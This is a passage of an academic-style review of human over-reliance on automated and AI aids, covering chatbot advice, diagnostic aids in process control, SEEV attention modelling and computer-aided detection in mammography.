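The experiments leave little doubt that access to a wrong chatbot lowers accuracy, because the researchers randomised whether it was right. It is harder to establish whether people stopped thinking. Pooling 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, Shaw and Nave report that people who consulted a wrong chatbot surrendered in 73.2% of cases, meaning that they gave its wrong answer. If participants rejected the chatbot's answer and answered correctly, Shaw and Nave counted the case as offloading. Because they classified participants based on their answers, someone who thought hard about the puzzle but missed the mistake would count as having surrendered, and someone who remembered the puzzle and dismissed the chatbot without thinking would count as having deliberated.

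Participants may also have followed the chatbot so often because its wrong answer was always the tempting one, which many of them would have given anyway. A person who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents, asks the chatbot and reads "10 cents" has followed its advice without changing her mind.

In the first experiment, access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles, and participants opened the chat on 53% of them. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. Participants followed the wrong answer on 80 of every 100 puzzles where they saw it, but by this rough estimate, they would have answered only about 27 of those 80 correctly without the chatbot.

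Participants also chose when to consult the chatbot, and they may have done so mainly on puzzles they had tried and failed to solve. Someone who deferred to the chatbot at that point would have run out of ideas, and may have deliberated a good deal before asking. Comparisons between frequent and rare users have the same problem, because the two groups differed before they saw any advice.

The links with personality also leave the question open. In the combined data, wrong advice harmed performance more, relative to right advice, among people who trusted AI more. It harmed performance less among people with higher need for cognition or higher *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which the researchers measured with a two-minute test. The last two links fit the idea that surrender is a failure to deliberate, but they also fit the cost-benefit account, because thinking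 is less of a burden for people who enjoy it or are good at it.

Need for cognition was also the least consistent of the three predictors. In either of the first two experiments alone, it did not reliably predict whether people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice, although it did in the combined data. Fluid intelligence predicted this in the first experiment but not the second, and trust predicted it in both.

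If people follow the chatbot because they believe it is right, we would expect reliance on it to be linked with trust. Someone who thinks a chatbot almost never fails at short arithmetic puzzles can reason deliberately that its answer is more likely to be right than her own. Shaw and Nave grant that surrender need not be irrational. They also attribute it partly to people treating the chatbot's fluent, confident answers as authoritative, so their account of missing deliberation includes a belief about the chatbot. The direction of the link is also uncertain, because participants rated their trust after the puzzles. People who had relied on the chatbot and thought they had done well may have reported more trust for that reason.

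To separate the explanations, researchers would need a measure of deliberation that does not depend on the final answer, or a manipulation that blocks deliberation without changing belief in the AI, such as a second task that occupies attention. Researchers registered a trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (2026), in August 2026, when it was still at the pre-trial stage.

### Human advisers and unrequested advice

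In a published reply, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues call the findings important but reject the theory built on them. They argue that cognitive surrender is ordinary deference, like a patient accepting a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasons. They expect that people would follow a confident human adviser who gave the same answers just as often, and with the same inflated confidence. They add that trust probably predicts deference to any authority, so the link between trust in AI and cognitive surrender reveals little that is specific to machines.

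They are promoting a rival theory, in which AI shapes what people see before either kind of thinking begins, and they argue for their prediction about human advisers without testing it in an experiment. Still, their objection is a good one, because Shaw and Nave did not compare the chatbot with a person. Without that comparison, the idea of a third system mostly names where the answer came from rather than explaining why people accept it. A human adviser who gives the same wrong answers would be easy to add to the design.

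Shaw and Nave asked participants how confident they were, but did not measure whether people would choose to withhold an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always say that they did not know. The researchers chose details that a language model would almost always get wrong.

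In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication with prewritten wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to the AI raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Unlike with the puzzles, participants could check the advice on these questions only against their own memories. But the fall in correct answers suggests that some of them gave up a memory that was more accurate than the advice.

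In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so participants could not choose whether to consult it. They declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without the AI's answer. The whole effect therefore cannot come from people seeking advice because they already trust it or are stuck. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they declined 7% of the time with automatic advice, which is still very low for questions on which the advice was nearly always wrong.

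These results are some of the better evidence that advice acts on the monitoring step, because saying "I don't know" comes close to reporting doubt directly, and the advice almost stopped people from saying it. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly suggest that the advice may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. But belief in the AI could produce the same pattern, because a person who thinks the AI knows the film has no reason to feel doubt, however carefully she has thought.

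## Checking less of the underlying data

One proposed explanation is that people with an automated aid look at less of the raw data that could contradict it. Psychologists use the word *sampling* for looking at a source of information from time to time, so this is an account of reduced sampling, whatever the reason for it. Researchers can test it by counting how many gauges a person looks at or how many files she opens, which is easier than observing effort or doubt.

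### Monitoring alone and alongside other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the classic evidence on complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people work at a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed either low or high for some participants, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

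After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability alternated. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability, so the failures were easy enough to see for someone who was looking. Parasuraman and his co-workers concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. On this reading, busy people see little reason to keep checking the gauges once the automation has behaved the same way for long enough, and are more likely to keep checking if its behavior keeps changing.

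### Whether a missed failure shows poor monitoring

That conclusion rests on missed malfunctions. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that these cannot support it. A person monitoring several displays can look at only one at a time, so she will miss some brief events however well she divides her attention. If a gauge stays in the red for 10 seconds and her other tasks let her check it only every 20 seconds, she will miss about half of these events even when she is monitoring as she should. To show that she is complacent, researchers have to work out how often she ought to look and then show that she looked less often.

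Moray calls someone who samples a display less than the optimum *complacent*, someone who samples it more *sceptical*, and someone who samples it optimally *eutactic*. The optimum depends on how quickly the display changes, how likely a failure is, and what the person neglects while looking at it. If a process almost never fails, the optimal amount of monitoring may be very small.

The objection weakens the 1993 result but does not refute it. People with highly reliable automation had a good reason to look elsewhere, so their misses might reflect a sensible allocation of attention. But the constant-reliability group also included people whose automation was consistently poor, and they had no such reason. It is hard to see why the best policy for the whole group would be to monitor less than people whose automation was poor only half of the time.

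*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best way is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation were found to monitor less efficiently, but they improved over time. Complacency should have had the opposite effect, because each success gives people more reason to stop looking. These participants may have needed time to learn how to divide their attention in an unfamiliar simulation.

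That verdict depends on the costs assumed in the model, and a model with other costs might classify the same looks differently. Surprisingly, reliability does not affect the optimum, even though under the checking rule a check is less worthwhile when an error is less likely.

### What leads people to look

An optimum describes where people should look. Christopher Wickens and his co-workers developed a model of where they actually do look, called SEEV after its four terms, which are salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form,

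P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

Here P(A) stands for how likely a person is to look at area A of her surroundings. The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are weights for how much each property counts. S is salience, or how strongly the area catches the eye, as a flashing light does. EF is the effort of getting to it, such as a turn of the head or a few clicks through a menu, and it has a minus sign because effort makes people less likely to look. EX is expectancy, or how often the person expects to find something new there. V is the value of the information for her tasks. Some versions multiply expectancy by value, since a display that changes constantly but is irrelevant to the task is not worth looking at.

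An invented example shows how an aid could reduce sampling. Suppose that, with all weights set to 1, a pilot's tracking display has S = 2, EF = 0, EX = 4 and V = 3, for a score of 9. Her gauges have S = 1, EF = 2, EX = 2 and V = 3, for a score of 4. If she divides her looks in proportion to the scores, the gauges get 4 out of 13, or 31%. She then gets a monitoring aid and comes to expect it to report anything of interest on the gauges. Their EX falls to 0, their score falls to 2, and they get 2 looks out of 11, or 18%. Without the tracking task, she would have nothing else to look at, so she would look at the gauges whatever she expected to find. Similarly, in the 1993 experiment, reliability made no difference when monitoring was the only task.

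SEEV also defines more precisely what it means to look in the wrong places. Expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere. Salience is a good reason only if the designers have made the important things salient, and effort is a good reason not to look only to the extent that looking takes time the person needs. An interface that shows the aid's output in red and keeps the raw data two menus down will draw people away from the data even if they know exactly how much the data matter. As with the effort account, SEEV is informative only when researchers set its parameter values before they see where people looked.

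### A simulation that records every check

For diagnoses, a simulation called AutoCAMS comes closer to meeting Moray and Inagaki's demand. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version in which the operator supervises the life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. Occasionally a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. The aid then turns on an alarm and displays a diagnosis, in most versions with a list of what to do. The operator has to choose a repair order, which takes 60 seconds to work, and control the faulty subsystem by hand in the meantime. If the order is wrong, the fault remains.

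She can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, but she has to click on each one to see it, and it disappears after 10 seconds. Each fault has its own symptoms. For most faults, two to four particular readings are enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis, but for the most complex ones she must also intervene in the system and see how it responds. She also has other tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

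Because the operator must click to see anything, the computer's log shows which evidence she could have used. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had no such record. Researchers can also use the log to calculate a *verification score*. Checking a diagnosis requires certain readings, and the score is the share of these that the operator opened. If she opens two of four required readings, she scores 0.5, however many irrelevant readings she also opens.

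Researchers can therefore compare what people sampled with a standard set in advance, as Moray and Inagaki asked. But this standard is stricter than the one they had in mind, because it includes everything an operator needs to verify the diagnosis fully. The optimal amount of checking would also depend on how rarely the aid errs and what else the operator could do with the time.

### How much the operators checked

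Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught 24 engineering students to find and manage faults by hand, and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. On a second day, the students practised on ten faults with a diagnostic aid. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid gave no alarm for two of the practice faults, while for the rest it worked perfectly. All of them then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

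On the first nine faults, the students opened an average of 60% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them (17 of 23) sent the wrong repair order. Manzey and colleagues later gave the figure as 75%, which would be 18 of the original 24. About 80% of those who made this commission error had checked incompletely just beforehand, but the rest had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

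Students who accepted the false diagnosis had also checked less from the start. On the nine faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, they had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who later caught the mistake. This is good evidence for reduced sampling because the researchers measured checking before the error happened and independently of it. But it is still a correlation, and a student who did not fully understand the life-support system would not have known which readings to open, and might also have failed to recognise a false diagnosis after opening them.

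Commission errors were much less common in another AutoCAMS study, by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey in 2008. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of its participants, or about five of 24, followed the false diagnosis. Participants in this study also tended to accept diagnoses without checking them properly, especially if they had never seen the aid fail. With so few people, the size of the gap between 21% and 74% is uncertain, but it does show that the rate of commission errors can vary even within one laboratory and one simulation.

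The evidence on omission errors is weaker. When the aid gives no alarm, there is no diagnosis to verify, so Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings the students opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training opened 19.1 readings a minute, while the others opened 14.4. At the first missed alarm of the test, 18% of the students who had experienced them in training failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80% of the others.

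Seeing the aid fail increased sampling and reduced omission errors, which suggests that the extra sampling reduced the errors. But students who noticed the first fault the aid missed had not opened significantly more readings than those who overlooked it. The click rate may be too crude to show the link, because it counts repeated looks at an irrelevant tank as monitoring. Students who had seen the aid miss faults may also have become quicker to suspect a fault when a reading looked slightly odd, which would help them without extra clicks.

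In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 56 students, complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and a third carried them out once the student had confirmed the plan. The researchers had expected the more automated aids to make students less careful. Lorenz and co-workers had earlier found more cross-checking among people whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. Manzey and colleagues think that result is hard to interpret, partly because the veto came with a fixed time limit that the other aid did not have.

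### How success and failure change checking

Some people check less than others from the start, but experience with the aid also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey tried to explain both with the model they proposed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It begins with *complacency potential*, a person's readiness to pay less attention when a machine is doing part of the job. This depends both on the person, including her attitude to technology and confidence in her own abilities, and on the machine, especially how reliable and consistent it is. Whether she acts on that readiness depends on the situation. If she is busy or tired, she withdraws attention from the raw data, and they call this an *attentional bias* in how she processes information.

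If the aid is right, she suffers no harm from having checked less, and her complacency potential rises a little, so she tends to check even less the next time. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this to learned carelessness, in which people who take a shortcut without being punished for it come to regard it as safe. If the aid is wrong and she notices the consequences, her complacency potential falls and she checks more.

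The loop that success starts is hard to escape because a person who checks less also finds fewer errors. Suppose the radiologist's software errs on 5% of images. She checks half of them, and a check reveals 80% of the errors. She will then discover errors on 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2% of all images. Unless she allows for the images she did not check, she will take 2% as the software's error rate. In the earlier example of the checking rule, with a loss of 100, a check was worth 4 at an error rate of 5%. At 2% it seems to be worth only 1.6, so she will stop checking if the effort of a check is equivalent to a loss of 2. After that she will learn of an error only if she hears about its consequences, and a missed tumour may take years to be discovered.

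The evidence is better for the correcting loop than for the self-reinforcing one. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the students with no experience of missed alarms overlooked the fault at the first missed alarm, but only 22% did so at the second, about the same as in the other group. They seem to have learned as much from one failure as the other group had learned from two in training. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues also found that failures of the aid had stronger effects than a run of correct performance.

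If success steadily lowers checking, the students should have opened fewer readings as the aid kept diagnosing faults correctly. Bahner and colleagues found no such decline over the first nine faults, either in how much the students checked the diagnoses or in how often they clicked between faults. The decline may already have happened in training, or 23 people may have been too few to show it. The 1993 result, in which a difference emerged after about 20 minutes, fits a gradual decline, but nobody counted how often participants looked at the underlying data in that experiment.

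The model also needs to be more specific about what people learn from failure. Missed alarms in training made the students monitor more between alarms, but did not make them check diagnoses more thoroughly or make fewer commission errors. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 study that found the reverse: false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more, but did not make them monitor more while the aid was silent. If complacency about the aid were a single general tendency, each kind of failure would have changed both monitoring and checking. People apparently judge separately whether the aid raises the alarm when it should and whether its diagnoses are right.

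Research on warning systems similarly distinguishes *reliance*, taking no precautions while the warning is silent, from *compliance*, acting when it sounds. Researchers still dispute whether the two are independent. Students who made omission errors in the 2008 experiment were no more likely than the others to make commission errors, but the sample was small enough that a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

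Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The AutoCAMS results suggest that training can help. After warnings alone, most of the students were still vulnerable to the first missed alarm, whereas experiencing a missed alarm protected most of them. This protection applied only to the kind of failure they had experienced, and even then it was incomplete.

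People may check less without holding any belief about the aid. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), by Farrell and Lewandowsky, simulates an operator as a connectionist network, a set of simple connected units whose links change in strength with experience. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator, which is often recommended to keep people attentive. This makes it plausible that people stop monitoring through ordinary learning, as a habit fades when nothing rewards it. But researchers knew about these effects before the model appeared, and several other theories can also explain them. A stronger test would be a prediction that only a learning account makes, such as exactly how fast monitoring should decline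 and recover.

### Viewing records and eye movements with AI aids

Recent studies of AI systems have recorded checking outside the control room. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people to answer questions about short videos (under a minute) or longer ones (one to five minutes). Some had only the videos, while others could also question an AI assistant that had access to the videos. Participants answered three rounds of three questions. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, but in the last it gave plausible wrong answers more than 90% of the time, without warning. The researchers counted participants as having checked the evidence if they watched more than half of the segment that contained the answer.

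In that last round, people gave 45% of their answers about short videos and 60% of their answers about long ones without having watched the relevant segment. About 20% of these answers were correct. People who had not watched the segment in a long video were right about half of the time with no AI and about 85% of the time with a helpful one. The deceptive assistant reduced accuracy much less among people who had watched the segment. Their accuracy was 9.4 points below that of the group without AI for short videos and 5.1 points below for long ones.

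The size of this difference suggests that most of the harm came from people not seeing the evidence. However, participants chose what to watch, so those who skipped the segment may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about being right. Skipping it was also not clearly a mistake, since the assistant had worked well for two rounds and helped people finish about 10% faster on short videos and 25% faster on long ones. People who had learned to expect right answers would have had little reason to watch a five-minute video, but they could have found out that the assistant had changed only by watching one.

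Confidence was nearly the same in all conditions, at about 4.5 on a five-point scale, and only slightly lower among people who had not watched. People who knew they were taking a risk by not checking would probably have reported much less confidence in those answers. They may have thought the risk was negligible, or it may not have occurred to them.

If effort keeps people from checking the raw data, as the minus sign in SEEV implies, then making the data easier to reach should lead people to check it more. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could click to read the evidence on the same page as the claim and the AI's prediction. They were able to evaluate the AI's output successfully with every type of explanation. The researchers think that placing the evidence there probably reduced the effort of using it, but they did not test this by moving the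 evidence elsewhere. Participants also became more critical when they read both the evidence and the AI's explanation and noticed that the two did not match.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, recorded the eye movements of 56 medical students and doctors as they judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI recommendation, which was right for 18 of the 24 images, appeared on the same screen. Half the participants could open a card that listed which part of the image to examine and what to look for there, but gave no verdict. When the recommendation was wrong, participants who could open the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the image more often than those who couldn't, and spent longer looking at the image.

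Everyone could already see the X-ray, so the card did not make the raw data easier to reach. It told people where to look, which in SEEV's terms may have raised their expectancy of finding something there. The extra looking may not have been a decision to check, because anyone who follows an instruction to examine the lower part of the lung will look at the image more. Following the instruction would not explain why the difference was clearest when the AI was wrong, unless people opened the card more often for those images. The researchers gave everyone wrong advice on the same six images, so those images may have been harder, and people might have opened the card more often for that reason. The experiment also had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether either group looked at the X-rays less than it would have unaided.

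## Attention drawn to what the aid marks

People in the chest X-ray experiment had to read the card before it could direct their eyes, but a circle drawn on the image needs no reading. According to the *spatial capture* account, the circle pulls the radiologist's gaze away from the rest of the image. An aid could therefore improve average performance by helping radiologists find marked tumours sooner, while making unmarked ones easier to miss.

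### Involuntary capture and learned search

A mark could narrow the search involuntarily. Bright or sudden marks attract the eyes even when people know the marks mean nothing, an effect the SEEV model includes as salience. People could also learn to search less widely. If most of the tumours a radiologist has found with the software were inside its circles, it makes sense for her to look there first, and she may stop once she has checked them.

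Involuntary capture explains where she looks first better than why she never looks elsewhere, since she can move her eyes again a moment later. It probably causes a missed tumour only when combined with another factor, such as a shortage of time or a feeling that the job is done. Fainter marks, or marks that appear only after an unaided search, should reduce involuntary capture, while a warning about the software's misses should do more to change a learned strategy. An image without circles has no marks to capture her gaze, but she could still cut her search short if she has learned to rely on the absence of marks.

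### Cueing experiments

Some of the early evidence comes from research on military displays. In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (1999), Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull had people search simulated terrain for hidden targets using a head-mounted or handheld display. The display pointed to some of the targets they expected, and they found these faster. But the cues also made them more likely to miss an uncued, unexpected target of higher priority. Yeh and Wickens found the same pattern in 2001, when participants piloted a simulated uncrewed aircraft.

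These misses aren't necessarily involuntary, because someone who has just found the target on the display may consider the search finished. However, in the 1999 study, cueing caused fewer misses when the symbols stayed fixed to the terrain than when they stayed fixed to the screen, even though both versions showed people where the target was.

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe recorded eye movements in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). Their 47 participants, who were not radiologists, searched for a target in a noisy image. An aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors for some of them. In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. People with the aid did better overall than people without it, but they missed more of the unmarked targets. In the second experiment, the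 marks gave information about what an item was, and they did not improve performance or reliably increase misses of unmarked targets.

In both experiments, people with the aid looked at a smaller share of the image, but this did not always lead to more misses, perhaps because the targets in the second experiment were easier to locate. Drew and his co-workers suggested that the marks can make people feel certain and so search incompletely, which seems more like a decision to stop searching than like the marks capturing attention.

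### Mammograms with missing and misplaced marks

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happens when real screening software fails. Twenty professional mammogram readers judged 60 cases, half of them with cancer, using software that prints marks on a paper copy of the films. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It put no marks on nine of those 20 cases and marked only the wrong places on the other 11.

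The readers missed so many cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. They had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the software. The table shows the share of correct decisions, meaning a recall for patients with cancer and no recall for the rest.

| Cases | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the aid marked correctly (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Cancers where the aid marked only the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
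| Cancers the aid left unmarked (9) | 46% | 21% |
| Normal cases with marks (12) | 87% | 92% |
| Normal cases without marks (18) | 88% | 94% |

The difference was statistically significant for both kinds of missed cancer, but not for the cancers the aid had marked correctly. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the rates fell from 54% to 33% for unmarked cancers and from 67% to 55% for cancers with marks in the wrong place.

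These figures compare two different groups of readers, and the researchers could not assign readers to them at random. The aided readers also recalled fewer patients of every kind, including those without cancer. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recall patients, either because the groups differed from the start or because the aid raised the readers' response criterion.

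The results also fit involuntary capture poorly. The largest fall, 25 points, was for cancers on films where the software had marked nothing, so no mark could have drawn the readers' eyes away. Where it had marked the wrong place, the fall was 13 points. This comparison is rough, because the unmarked cancers were harder to begin with. The procedure also made capture less likely, because the marks were on paper and the readers had instructions to study the films before looking at the marks.

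A learned rule that unmarked cases are usually normal explains the largest fall better. All the aided readers had used the software in an earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases, so an unmarked case had an 8% to 25% chance of being a cancer. In the new set the chance was 33%, and nobody had told the readers that the software would miss more cancers.

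Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, found better evidence that the location of marks matters. They reanalysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had judged every case both with and without the software, and the software had made no difference on average. They examined where readers had marked suspicious areas on paper forms for 45 of the less obvious cancer cases, and found two opposite effects. With the software, readers marked cancer areas that it had correctly prompted 1.6 percentage points more often, and other cancer areas 4.7 points less often.

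Because the same people judged the same tissue twice, differences between readers cannot explain this result. The effects are much smaller than in the 2004 study, though that study used cases on which the software did unusually badly. Readers were also 12.3 points more likely to mark harmless areas if the software had marked them. But a form cannot show whether a reader overlooked an area or noticed and dismissed it, so these data do not establish that the marks narrowed the readers' search.

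The forms also showed that about 13.5% of the recalls in these cancer cases were based on harmless tissue rather than the cancer. The 2004 study counted any recall of a cancer patient as correct. Some readers may have recalled a patient because of a misplaced mark without finding her tumour, in which case the 53% in the table is too high.

### Complacency or distraction

The 2004 paper suggested that some readers had probably become complacent and paid less attention to films without marks. It also suggested that readers may have missed cancers by noticing an abnormality and then reinterpreting it as harmless because the software had not marked it. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argued that complacency could not account for the effects the team had found, which could occur even in readers who said they distrusted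 the software.

False marks may be one cause of this. The software placed about two marks on each case, most of them on harmless tissue, and readers tend to want an explanation for each one. A reader who thinks most marks are worthless still spends time on them, and may have too little time or attention left to finish her search. She may also overlook a correct mark if it is among several obviously wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, the 2008 paper estimated that the most accurate 10 to 20% of readers made more errors with the software on moderately difficult cancers, even when it had marked those cancers correctly. This would make sense if the marks distracted them.

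Readers can distrust the software's marks and still rely on their absence. If the software marks almost every film, its marks are easy to ignore, but a film it leaves unmarked probably is normal. Readers who learn this from experience are being sensible, but they will still miss the occasional unmarked tumour.

The 2009 paper makes a good case that distrust does not protect people from omission errors. It is less convincing as evidence against complacency, because many of the mechanisms it proposes are conjectures drawn from its own results and earlier literature. Distraction by false marks also does not easily explain the largest fall in the 2004 study, since unmarked films have no marks to distract anyone. Reliance on the absence of marks can explain that fall, but Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, because it is hard to tell sensible reliance from complacency without a standard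 for how thoroughly people should search an unmarked film.

### Eye tracking with current AI systems

Recent eye-tracking studies disagree about whether marks make people search less of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared how radiologists read screening mammograms with and without an AI system. The study involved 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, according to a news report by Hall (2025). With the AI, the radiologists looked longer at the areas with lesions and covered less of the breast, as the capture account predicts. But their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change, and a combined measure of how well they separated cancers from normal cases rose by 4%. Searching less of the image may do little harm if the AI marks nearly everything that matters.

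Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite change in coverage. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around possible lesions, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they first looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner. They then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an earlier study of colon scans in which marks also drew radiologists to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading.

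The boxes clearly drew people's gaze but did not keep them from looking elsewhere. This result comes from only three people. All three saw the boxes in their first session, so they may just have read less carefully in the second. The gaze analysis also covered only images with correct boxes, whereas attentional capture should be harmful when the mark is missing or wrong.

Accuracy on the 12 lesions without any box differed among the three radiologists, although the numbers are tiny. Two did slightly better on these images in the session with boxes. The third found eight of the 12 lesions in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them. This radiologist's answers matched the presence or absence of a box on about 95% of all images. The other two used the same display but did not show the effect, which suggests that it depended on how the third radiologist used the boxes and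 not just on their power to attract the eye.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which the AI was wrong. Ten experienced British readers judged 60 mammogram cases unaided and, six weeks later, with AI support. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI support. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) on these cases with AI support, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47.

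That change in looking is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, and a fixation rate does not show which parts of the image the readers neglected. Fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues report the shorter fixations for cases where the AI raised a false alarm, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, reports them for cancers the AI missed. Neither version is much evidence of spatial capture.

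The false alarms are more informative. On normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers recalled fewer patients when they used the AI, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram with three AI marks, which had suspicion scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked harmless tissue on it for recall when unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The marks may have drawn readers to examine tissue that the low scores then reassured them about. Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain some of the cancers they missed.

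Pesapane and co-workers added heat maps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI's output. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists who saw altered AI recommendations before making their own judgments followed them in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and in 17.8% with them. It is not obvious why colour that only captured attention would halve these errors. The radiologists may have used the maps to check the AI's advice, but they also read the cases with heat maps last, after more practice, and the study did not track their eyes.

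### Separating the mark from the message

If attentional capture causes the errors, they should depend on where the cue appears and how noticeable it is, as well as on the information it gives. An aid could mark the same location with a bright circle, a faint outline or a sentence such as "possible mass, upper left". Under capture, people should miss the most elsewhere when the aid uses the bright circle. If people rely on the aid because they believe it, the format should make little difference as long as they understand the message.

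The cost was smaller when the symbols were fixed to the terrain, even though the cue conveyed the same location, which gives some support for capture. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) also found that people searching mammograms were more likely to misidentify a mass if it fell outside the aid's mark, but people can misidentify a mass they have looked at. In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a wrong mark made people more likely to report a cancer as a harmless mass, so they had found the mass but misjudged it. In the same series of experiments, a stronger warning about the aid's mistakes reduced over-reliance, which is easier to explain if people were following a strategy than if the marks were drawing their eyes involuntarily.

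Researchers can also test for the learned strategy when no marks are on the screen. In some screening procedures, the reader searches the image unaided and sees the software's marks only afterwards. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment to test whether readers search less thoroughly the first time because they know the marks are coming, an effect that capture could not cause.

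A good test of capture would place wrong marks at different distances from a tumour and vary their brightness, while keeping the aid's message and accuracy the same. If capture causes misses, they should increase with brightness and probably with distance, and most of the missed tumours should be ones that people never looked at. If people look straight at a tumour and still pass the image as clear, the mark has not kept their eyes away from it, so the error must arise later.

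## Looking at the data without taking it in

According to the looking-but-not-seeing account, people sometimes open the right evidence to check an aid's advice but do not process what they see.

The account is modelled on *inattentional blindness*, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. In a well-known demonstration, people count the passes between basketball players in a film, and about half of them do not notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Manzey and colleagues compared this to what they saw in operators with a diagnostic aid. They argue that attention does not always follow the eyes, so people can miss even what they look at directly.

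The comparison with the gorilla experiment is loose, because people counting basketball passes have no reason to look for a gorilla. An operator who opens a reading to check a diagnosis is looking for the very number she misses. Her lapse is more like that of a reader who reaches the bottom of a page and realises that she has taken in none of it.

Earlier research on monitoring provides some precedents. In a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which Manzey and colleagues cite, pilots looked at the indicator that shows the automation's current mode and still made errors about the mode. The study's eye tracking is good evidence that they looked, but a pilot can also read the mode correctly and misunderstand what the aircraft will do in it.

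### Complete checks and wrong repairs

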